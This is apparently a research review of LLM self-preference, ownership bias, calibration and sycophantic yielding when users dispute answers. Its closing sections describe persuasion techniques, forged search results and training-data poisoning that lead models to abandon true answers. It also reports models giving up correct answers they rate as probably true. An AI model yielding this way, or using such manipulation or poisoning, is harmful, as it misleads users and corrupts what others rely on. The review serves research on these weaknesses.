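Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) first proposed that predictability explains self-preference, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models, and asked eight models to judge such pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of any model.

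The researchers then measured how predictable each reply was to six of the judges. Five of them clearly favoured replies with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the win rate at a given difference in perplexity was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. Replies also tended to have lower perplexity for the model that had written them. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own text because they favour familiar text in general.

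However, they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the model with the strongest self-preference. One of the open models, oasst-pythia-12b, is also a partial counterexample, because it favoured predictable text more than people did but slightly underrated its own replies.

This study also measures perplexity over the whole reply, most of which is phrasing rather than factual claims. A judge that prefers predictable text may therefore prefer a familiar style rather than a claim that many sources repeat. A popular myth written awkwardly could have a higher perplexity than an obscure truth written in the model's usual style.

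### When a model's own answer is better

A good model may choose its own answers because they are good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, describe the problem with a simple formula:

P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is how much better its answer is, b is its bias towards itself, and σ is the logistic function. A judge with δ = 1 and b = 0 chooses its own answer 73% of the time, and so does one with δ = 0 and b = 1. The first is fair and the second is biased, but their choices look the same.

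To separate self-preference from answer quality, Chen and colleagues took the share of wins a model gave its own answers and subtracted the share that a panel of three other models gave them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen did not favour itself. The panel is an imperfect standard, as it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

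Under this method, poor judgement can also look like bias. A judge that guesses at random will pick its own answers about half the time. If those answers were better only 8% of the time, its measured bias would be 42 points even if it didn't favour itself. Chen and colleagues found that small models are more biased, measuring 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion, but poor judgement may explain much of this difference.

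*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes controlling for question difficulty by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the question is simply too hard for the judge, both rates should be high.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both. They treated these as the results for three of the models:

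| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose another model's designated answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. If a preference for predictable text were the main influence on judges, and their own text were usually the most predictable, far fewer should have disfavoured their own answers. However, Yang and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, and their equal-quality pairs depend on two scoring models that agreed only moderately (correlation 0.66). If the scoring models undervalue something that Claude rewards, Claude could seem biased against its own answers while applying the same standard to all answers.

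### Self-preference at equal perplexity

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, which avoids the need for a panel. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges to decide whether an answer met specific criteria. In IFEval, the criteria are instructions such as using no commas. In LiveCodeBench, they are tests that a piece of code must pass. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

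self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes) / (the same share for unrelated models)

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed. The ratio between these rates is about 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Part of the gap arises because models that code better make subtler mistakes. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three capable models, one at a time, on tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.56 at low reasoning effort and 1.63 at high.

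A model could wrongly pass its own code without preferring it. If it misread the problem when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when checking. This would explain why GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass incorrect programs from a related OpenAI model. When a user disputes an answer, a model that repeats its original mistake while checking will seem to confirm the answer, even if its judgment isn't affected by who wrote it or how predictable the wording is.

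For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues tested predictability by sorting all the answers a judge had graded into four groups by perplexity. Most of the judges' own answers fell into the lowest group, so only that group allows a reliable comparison. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and split its own answers by the reply:

| Test | Lowest-perplexity answers | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it didn't recognise |
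|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, judges still favoured their own work over other highly predictable answers, so predictability can't easily explain all of their self-preference. The HealthBench and IFEval rows are less informative. On HealthBench, the nine judges' overall ratios average about 0.99, so there was almost no self-preference to explain. On IFEval, the ratio in the lowest-perplexity group doesn't differ reliably from 1. The comparison is also rough, because a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in the same group.

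Self-recognition made a clear difference on code. An earlier study by Panickssery and colleagues similarly found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more. But it is unclear whether recognition causes the higher marks. A model might recognise an answer partly because it is predictable, or claim an answer as its own because it looks correct, and the predictability or apparent correctness could be what raises the mark.

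Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in the same lively style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B's measured bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style evidently affects that model's judgements, but the rewriting would also have made its own answers harder for it to recognise and to predict.

### Predictability across languages

An answer and its translation can differ greatly in how predictable they are. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a right and a wrong answer to each question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most of the models tended to favour the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language.

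The researchers then tested whether low perplexity explained this preference. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual phrasing, then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the content. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a multilingual judge, the correlation between preference and perplexity was around −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

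Even when the differences in perplexity were equal, the language of the answers affected the choice. This effect was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could have made perplexity seem less important than it is.

Even the modest correlation may overstate the effect of fluency. A model that has learned the right answer will tend to give it a higher probability and also choose it. Preference and perplexity would then be correlated because both reflect what the model has learned. To isolate fluency, a study would need to vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning or language.

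### What training for chat does to confidence

A judge's choice between two answers doesn't show how confident it is in either. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured confidence directly in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

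They also tested the effect of the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers used the probabilities of all four options as confidence. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Post-trained, without the chat template | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
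| Post-trained, with the chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training made the models somewhat more accurate but caused most of the decline in calibration, and the chat template caused a little more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the models used to score replies during training tend to reward confident replies whether or not they are correct, which may be part of the cause. Training on human preferences may also contribute by shifting probability from reasonable alternatives to a single answer.

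Post-training weakens the link between token probability and how often a claim appears in human text. If a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, that may roughly match how often people give that answer. After post-training, the same answer might get 0.95, partly because raters liked confident replies.

### The same answer from the user or the model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in an answer because it is their own. They put the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this with all four options for every question, including ones the model would not have chosen.

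The models were consistently more confident in answers that appeared as their own, which the researchers call ownership bias. The table shows the average increase in confidence, in percentage points. "In words" means the model chose one of seven confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high".

| Models and questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
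| Six open models, same subjects without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, school mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Predictability can't easily explain this, because the answer is the same in both cases. The bias also extended to answers the model was unlikely to write. For some wrong options, confidence was near zero when they appeared in the user's message, but as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly trust their own process for writing answers, as if they would only give answers they were confident in. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had inserted it.

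The two prompts about confidence differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the effect. The user's message also presented the answer as part of the question, without arguing for it or contradicting the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models trust themselves more than a user who sincerely disagrees.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced average ECE by 9.8 points for P(True), 17.9 for stated percentages and 26.1 for confidence expressed in words. The change requires no further training, so a developer could easily add it to a system that checks its answers before replying to an objection.

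The test may overstate how well the remedy works in practice. Three of every four answers the models assessed were wrong, so anything that lowered their confidence would tend to improve calibration. Only one of the four options could be right, so confidence in them should have totalled 100%. The total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the models' own and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Presenting the answers as the user's therefore reduced the excess but didn't remove it. Lower average confidence also doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

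### Showing a model its first answer

Ownership of an answer could also affect whether a model changes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice, and then answered the same question again. The advice supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and it agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. When answering again, the model could see its first answer in some cases, while in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

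The second answer differed from the first 13.1% of the time when the first was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. People show a similar tendency to favour an option because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

Part of this difference may come from chance rather than bias. The researchers drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, and a model that can't see its first answer can't deliberately repeat it. If it gives one of two options a probability of 0.7 both times, its two answers will differ 42% of the time. The effect on confidence is better evidence of bias. With blank advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was almost perfectly calibrated when that answer was hidden, but about 21 points too high when it was visible.

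Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the visible answer. They asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. If it had been copying, it would have kept the wrong answer. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the correct answer was visible. So the model was usually reconsidering the question, though it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly. Copying could also be more common on harder questions, where a wrong answer is less obvious.

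Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was there. In a further experiment, they told the model that the visible first answer came from a different model:

| Experiment | Answer changed, first answer visible | Answer changed, first answer hidden |
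|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Invented cities, facts in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The bias persisted with invented cities but disappeared when the answer was presented as not the model's own. Neither copying nor a preference for predictable text easily explains this, since the same answer was still visible. Larger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, also kept visible answers more often, though all these models are now old.

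When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model still changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the first answer was visible, compared with 85.0% if it was hidden.

### How much is predictability and how much ownership?

The evidence for an effect of ownership is stronger than the evidence for an effect of predictability, because experimenters changed who had supposedly given an answer while keeping the answer the same. The evidence for predictability is mostly correlational, and the correlations are modest where researchers have separated perplexity from other influences. Predictability probably has some effect, especially on judgments of style, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason models stand by their own answers.

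Telling a model that an answer is its own doesn't always raise the answer's score, though. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling the same material as the judge's own or as someone else's changed its score, which familiarity can't explain. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, telling judges who had written each answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%. One possible reason is that a model told to grade its own work corrects for favouring itself, whereas a model continuing a conversation treats its earlier message as true. The results from conversations are more relevant to disputes with users.

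A model that keeps its answer whenever its confidence is high enough may not be relying on familiarity. A preference for predictable text would favour answers in a familiar form, and perhaps common claims, but ownership can raise confidence in any answer the model has given, however obscure. For example, if 65% confidence is justified and ownership adds 16 points, the answer passes a threshold of 80%, whether it is a widespread myth or a birthday the model has just made up.

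Nobody has yet directly compared the effects of an answer's predictability and its attribution to the model. An experiment could do so by presenting common and rare answers, with truth held constant, as coming from either the model or the user. The multiple-choice test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues already provides part of this design, since each question has options of differing probability and every option appears under both attributions. If attributing an option to the model raised the model's confidence by about the same amount for probable and improbable options, the two influences would be largely separate. If the increase were much larger for probable options, predictability would be part of what makes a model trust an answer as its own.

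## Does familiarity decide whether a model holds its answer under challenge?

A model's confidence matters in a dispute only if it affects whether the model changes its answer. In 2024, two groups tested whether it does by using text in the prompt, rather than objections from users, to contradict the models.

### Early evidence from contradicting text

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. They recorded each model's answer and, for the three models where it was available, the average probability of the answer's tokens. Then they repeated each question with a document that gave either the right answer or an altered one. For example, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of one psychiatric drug was 20 mg, but the correct dose is 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure,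 but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave an implausible 300 mg.

Models adopted the document's answer less often when their own first answer was more probable. A 10-percentage-point increase in that probability was associated with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in how often they adopted the document's answer, depending on the model and subject.

However, probability was a poor guide to which subjects GPT-4o answered more accurately. Its answers about names had an average probability of 85% and were right 44.5% of the time, while its answers about Olympic records averaged 50% and were right 63% of the time. With a single threshold for all subjects, it would have kept its answers about names more often when challenged than its more accurate answers about records. Predictable spelling may again have raised the average for names, whereas every digit of a record is uncertain.

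Wu and colleagues also tried a simple confidence rule, in which the model keeps its first answer if that answer was more probable than the one it gives after reading the document. A second version compares percentiles instead, because answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities. These are GPT-4o's error rates:

| Rule | Followed the document when only its own answer was right | Kept its own answer when only the document was right |
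|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 4% |
| Compare probabilities | 39% | 9% |
| Compare percentiles | 21% | 17% |

The percentile rule raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but that figure gives equal weight to right and wrong documents. If 90% of the conflicting documents were right, the rule would increase the combined rate of the two kinds of error from about 10% of cases to 17%. Whether a confidence rule helps therefore depends on how reliable the conflicting source is.

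Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured familiarity more directly. They used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and counted how often a name appeared within 50 words of the correct answer to a question about it. They then measured how susceptible the model's answer was to statements in the prompt:

susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer, given the statement)

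H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the prompt contains one of two equally likely statements. If the model gives the first answer a probability of 90% after one statement and 10% after the other, susceptibility is 0.37. If it gives that answer 90% after both, susceptibility is zero.

In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the frequency of the pairing. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation, partly because susceptibility was rarely high for frequent pairings but could be high or low for rare ones. Du and colleagues also compared real names with invented ones on 122 types of question. The model was significantly less susceptible when asked about real names on 73 types with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions.

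This is evidence that familiarity makes an answer harder to change, but it is only loosely related to disagreement. Each type of question came with 600 statements, and only six mentioned any particular name, so the score mostly reflects how the model reacts to statements about something else. Because Du and colleagues counted mentions of the correct answer, the model may also have been less susceptible simply because it knew those facts better.

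An earlier study of chat assistants seems to suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) told five assistants that their answers didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%, and they were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern was similar when the assistants had stated more than 95% confidence in their answers.

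That restriction probably excluded few answers, though, since average stated confidence ranged from 90.6% for Claude 1.3 to 98.9% for GPT-4. The result shows that high stated confidence didn't stop models from changing their answers when challenged. This is consistent with the finding that token probability, which varies much more, has a gradual effect.

### Unfamiliar statements in the prompt

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models with statements that varied in familiarity. They asked each model whether true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt for the model to treat as true. Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific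 Ocean, and others used made-up names, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates.

The researchers counted a retraction when a model stopped calling a true statement true. The median retraction rates were:

| Added statements | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of real names | 51% | 49% |
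| Invented, with the letter patterns of fictional names | 53% | 67% |

Unfamiliar statements made the models clearly less stable than familiar fiction did. Odd spelling is an unlikely explanation, because the letter patterns were matched. The difference was smaller for medicines.

This is weak evidence about how models respond when a user disagrees, because none of the added statements contradicted the ones the models had to judge. The study also varied the familiarity of the added text, not of the beliefs being tested. The answer options may explain part of the effect. After a hundred statements about places that don't exist, "neither true nor false" may look like the expected reply, and Dies and colleagues counted it as a retraction.

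Their analysis of which truths the models retracted addresses the question more directly. In 15 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included clusters about rare or obscure things, such as ptomaine and nard. If that pattern held in conversation, users could talk a model out of an obscure truth more easily than a famous one. But the analysis was exploratory. Another language model proposed the themes, and the researchers didn't count how often the retracted facts appear in training text.

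### Disagreeing and supplying an answer

A user who disagrees may only say that the model is wrong, or may also offer another answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, varied these separately in open models, most of them small. The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong:

| What the user did next | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
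|---|---|---|
| Asked for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreed with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreed without offering an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Stated the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Disagreed and stated the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Stated a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Disagreed and stated a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the answer the user supplies accounts for nearly all of the model's changes of answer, and the act of disagreeing for almost none. This fairly describes how the model corrected its mistakes. But disagreement alone made it abandon 71 of its 119 right answers, almost as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did. Evidently an objection could make the model abandon its answer, and a supplied answer then determined what it switched to.

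These results are hard to explain by confidence alone. The model started with the same 119 right answers and the same confidence each time, but it changed between 5 and 77 of those answers depending on what the user said next.

Some models distinguish good suggestions from bad ones much better. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, got about 140 of the same questions right. It gave up only eight of those answers when a user disagreed and suggested a wrong one, but it corrected 50 of its roughly 60 mistakes when the user suggested the right answer.

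Tran also followed four measures of confidence through the conversations with Qwen2.5 7B. One was a probe trained to tell right first answers from wrong ones. The table shows how each measure changed, and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones before and after a user disagreed and offered a wrong answer:

| Measure | Change when asked again | Change after a wrong suggestion | AUROC before | AUROC after |
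|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

When the user just asked again, the model became less confident by one measure and more confident by two others. Sequence likelihood probably rose because the first answer was still in the conversation and easy to repeat. The model had no new evidence, and neither did Gemma in the experiments where seeing its own first answer made it overconfident. A rule that measured likelihood after the objection would therefore score the model higher for repeating itself.

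P(True) performed best, and it may also help explain why the model yielded. When the model dropped a right answer after a wrong suggestion, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average. P(True) can't start above 1, so its average for the new answers must have been at most about 0.16. The model seems to have adopted answers it would have rated as probably false. If so, it had the information it needed to keep its right answers but didn't use it.

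The exact pattern is specific to this model. Tran also checked four other models. Likelihood rose on re-asking in three of them, and P(True) again barely changed.

A model can keep repeating a wrong answer and still abandon it when given the right one. Qwen kept all 81 of its wrong answers when first asked to answer again. Three more requests corrected only two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. Across four models, retrieved sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, while those on the subject without it corrected 2% to 12%.

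### Answers that only look certain

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, also found that a model that consistently answers a question correctly can still abandon its answer under challenge. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

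Xu and colleagues suggest that a fact is more secure when the model also knows related facts. In one case, a model correctly answered that a railway in Waldo County, Maine, began in Belfast, but denied that Belfast is in Waldo County. When a misleading text said that Burnham Junction was in the county, the model switched to Burnham Junction. To measure this kind of support, the researchers asked about eight related questions for each fact and calculated

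neighbourhood consistency = (share of attempts that get the fact right) × (geometric mean of the same share for the related questions)

If a model always gets a fact right and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

They then tested four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, using only facts that each model had answered correctly every time. When other agents contradicted or distracted the models, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on roughly the highest-scoring third of facts, and by 23% to 29% on the lowest-scoring facts. Ordinary consistency couldn't have predicted this difference, because it was perfect for all the facts.

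Familiarity might explain the result just as well. Another language model rated the popularity of the facts from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model may hold popular facts more firmly because it has seen them more often, because it knows more about the subject, or both. Xu and colleagues didn't compare high-scoring and low-scoring facts that were equally popular, which would help separate these explanations.

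Their training experiment is some evidence against a simple effect of repetition. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B didn't know and trained it on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers about them, or about 100 per fact. Afterwards it got 92.4% of the facts right, but only 30.9% when the prompt contained misleading material. Further training to give the same answer amid varied surrounding text raised accuracy with misleading material to 60.6%, while accuracy without it barely changed, at 93.0%.

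Repeating a fact many times therefore taught the model the fact but didn't make it reliably hold its answer when challenged. Pretraining might work differently, since it presents common facts in many contexts and not just as questions and answers. Xu and colleagues also didn't vary the number of repetitions, so more repetition might have made the answers firmer.

### What predicts yielding in current models

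The most systematic study of recent models is Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They tested eight models from different developers, with reasoning turned off, on 200 questions. After the model's first reply, a scripted user pressed a particular answer three times, sometimes adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Leaving out conversations where the model agreed from the start, the models ended up adopting the user's answer at these rates:

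| Type of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where refuting it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict yielding and then removed one factor at a time. The full model scored 0.523 on a measure of fit. Removing the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the style of pressure lowered it by 0.009. Part of the effect of question type must come from questions about personal choices, where agreeing with the user isn't a factual mistake. The style of pressure may have mattered so little because the user always named an answer. In Tran's study, whether the user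 named one made a large difference.

The puzzles show that something other than familiarity affects whether models yield. The researchers generated them for the study, so no answer could have been common in training text. They asked an easy and a hard question about the same puzzle, and every model yielded more on the hard questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that models keep their answers when they can easily check the user's claim.

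On the hard questions, the models gave in 3.5% of the time on problems they could usually solve and 35.5% of the time on problems they usually couldn't. In the second group, they mostly swapped one wrong answer for another. Two of the models also took the test with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted the user's answer to any puzzle or system of equations.

Familiarity may still matter for facts. A model without a search tool can check a factual claim only by recalling what it learned, and models have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones. The established facts in this study were mostly common knowledge in science and civics, so models may have defended them well because the facts were familiar. Without obscure facts for comparison, we can't tell whether the 1.3% rate applies to everything a model knows or only to what is widely known.

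*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a source's credibility also affects whether models yield to its claim. It tested four 2026 models on cases where the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they usually switched to the source's. Telling them that only a private grader would see their reply made little difference, which suggests that they weren't changing answers just to please the user.

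Responding to a source's reliability is sensible, but the models differed greatly in how often they adopted the user's answer. On a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

The paper acknowledges that Opus may have held its first answers with more confidence, but confidence can't fully explain differences in yielding. Instructions to resist the user's influence made the same model yield less to both users and credible sources, even though its training and its familiarity with the answers hadn't changed.

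In two small open models, researchers found 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users and set them to zero. The models then yielded less to users but also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on other tasks hardly changed. A model's readiness to revise its answers therefore seems to depend partly on weights separate from those that hold its general knowledge.

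### Do models already follow a familiarity-based rule?

In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues found that models adopted contrary answers less often as the token probability of their original answers rose, but the decline was gradual, whereas a strict confidence threshold would make adoption drop from 100% to zero at a single point. Going from almost no probability to near certainty would lower adoption by only about 45 percentage points on the steepest slope they measured and by about 10 on the shallowest. Token probability is also only partly a matter of familiarity, and when Du and colleagues measured familiarity itself, the relationship was weak.

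Today's models are probably slightly more likely to hold a familiar answer to a factual question, but they don't appear to follow a rule based on familiarity. Well-known facts seem easier for them to recall, and hence to defend. But their behaviour also depends heavily on whether they can work out the answer, whether the user offers an alternative, how reliable the source seems, and how the developer trained them. A developer who wanted a model to follow a confidence threshold would have to add one, as Wu and colleagues did.

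The evidence that models hold familiar answers even slightly more firmly comes mostly from true answers, where familiarity and knowledge go together. A model might keep its answer about the capital of France because the answer is common or because it has learned a lot that supports it. Common mistakes could separate the two explanations, because a model might have seen a mistake often but also learned facts that contradict it. Tran's persistent errors are the closest to such a test, and the models readily gave up most of them when someone supplied the right answer. But Tran didn't measure how common those errors are in human text, so they may be specific to the models rather than mistakes that many people make.

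## Would steadfastness based on familiarity protect against manipulation?

A user who wants a model to abandon a true answer can repeat a false claim, invent an expert or paste in a forged article, but can't change how often the true answer appeared in the training text. Suppose a model's confidence depends on that frequency, and the model measures its confidence before reading the user's objection. If it keeps every answer whose confidence is above a threshold, it will keep a true answer that appeared often enough in training, however long the user argues.

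The rule helps most against persistent users. If a model has a 5% chance of giving in each time a user presses a false claim, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the rule, repeating the claim does not improve the user's chance of success.

### How easily models give up true answers

Without such a rule, many models are easy to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models yes-or-no questions, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The messages relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Averaged over these four approaches, the models moved from the right answer to the wrong one at these rates:

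| Model | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% |

Every model gave way more often on the medical questions. This is the study's closest comparison of well-known and obscure facts, and it fits the idea that models hold familiar facts more firmly. But medical evidence is often mixed, which may leave more room for argument regardless of familiarity. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence.

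Asking the models to state their confidence made them yield sooner. Further training on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's resistance to 98.6%, but left the Llama models below 14%. This measure of resistance doesn't show whether a model can still accept a correction.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models try to persuade each other of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (it was Munich). When the persuaders chose their own approach, they mostly repeated themselves, and even the best struggled to succeed more than half the time. They did better when told to use a particular technique. In the Roth example, an appeal to authority persuaded GPT-4o where a long list of arguments had failed. Telling persuaders to use the "fluency effect" also worked well on GPT-4o, although the term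 refers here to a writing strategy, not to how predictable the text was to the model.

Some of this persuasion was shallow, since listeners that had accepted a false answer often didn't repeat it when Ju and colleagues reworded the question. They also grouped the facts by subject and found that the best technique varied between groups, but these groups don't show whether listeners were harder to mislead about famous facts than obscure ones.

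These models are all old. In Yang and colleagues' study of newer ones, users who insisted on a false answer three times succeeded on only 1.3% of questions about established facts. The rule would therefore add little protection when users simply insist on false answers about well-known facts.

Forged evidence is a harder test. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a detailed false account made to look like a web search result. The model often adopted the false claim, even when it had previously known the truth. A model following a familiarity rule would have resisted the forgery, since a forged page doesn't change its training data. But it would also have resisted a genuine page reporting that a well-known fact had changed.

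The rule does not protect a true answer that falls below the threshold, because the model drops it as soon as a user objects. A manipulator can also avoid a well-known fact and dispute an obscure one that bears on it. For example, a model might maintain that a vaccine is safe, yet accept a user's invented report that one local batch was contaminated.

### Planting documents in the training text

Because the rule protects whatever the training text contains, a manipulator who can't win the argument may try to change the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew, so a larger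 dataset didn't dilute the attack. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, gives the number as 250.

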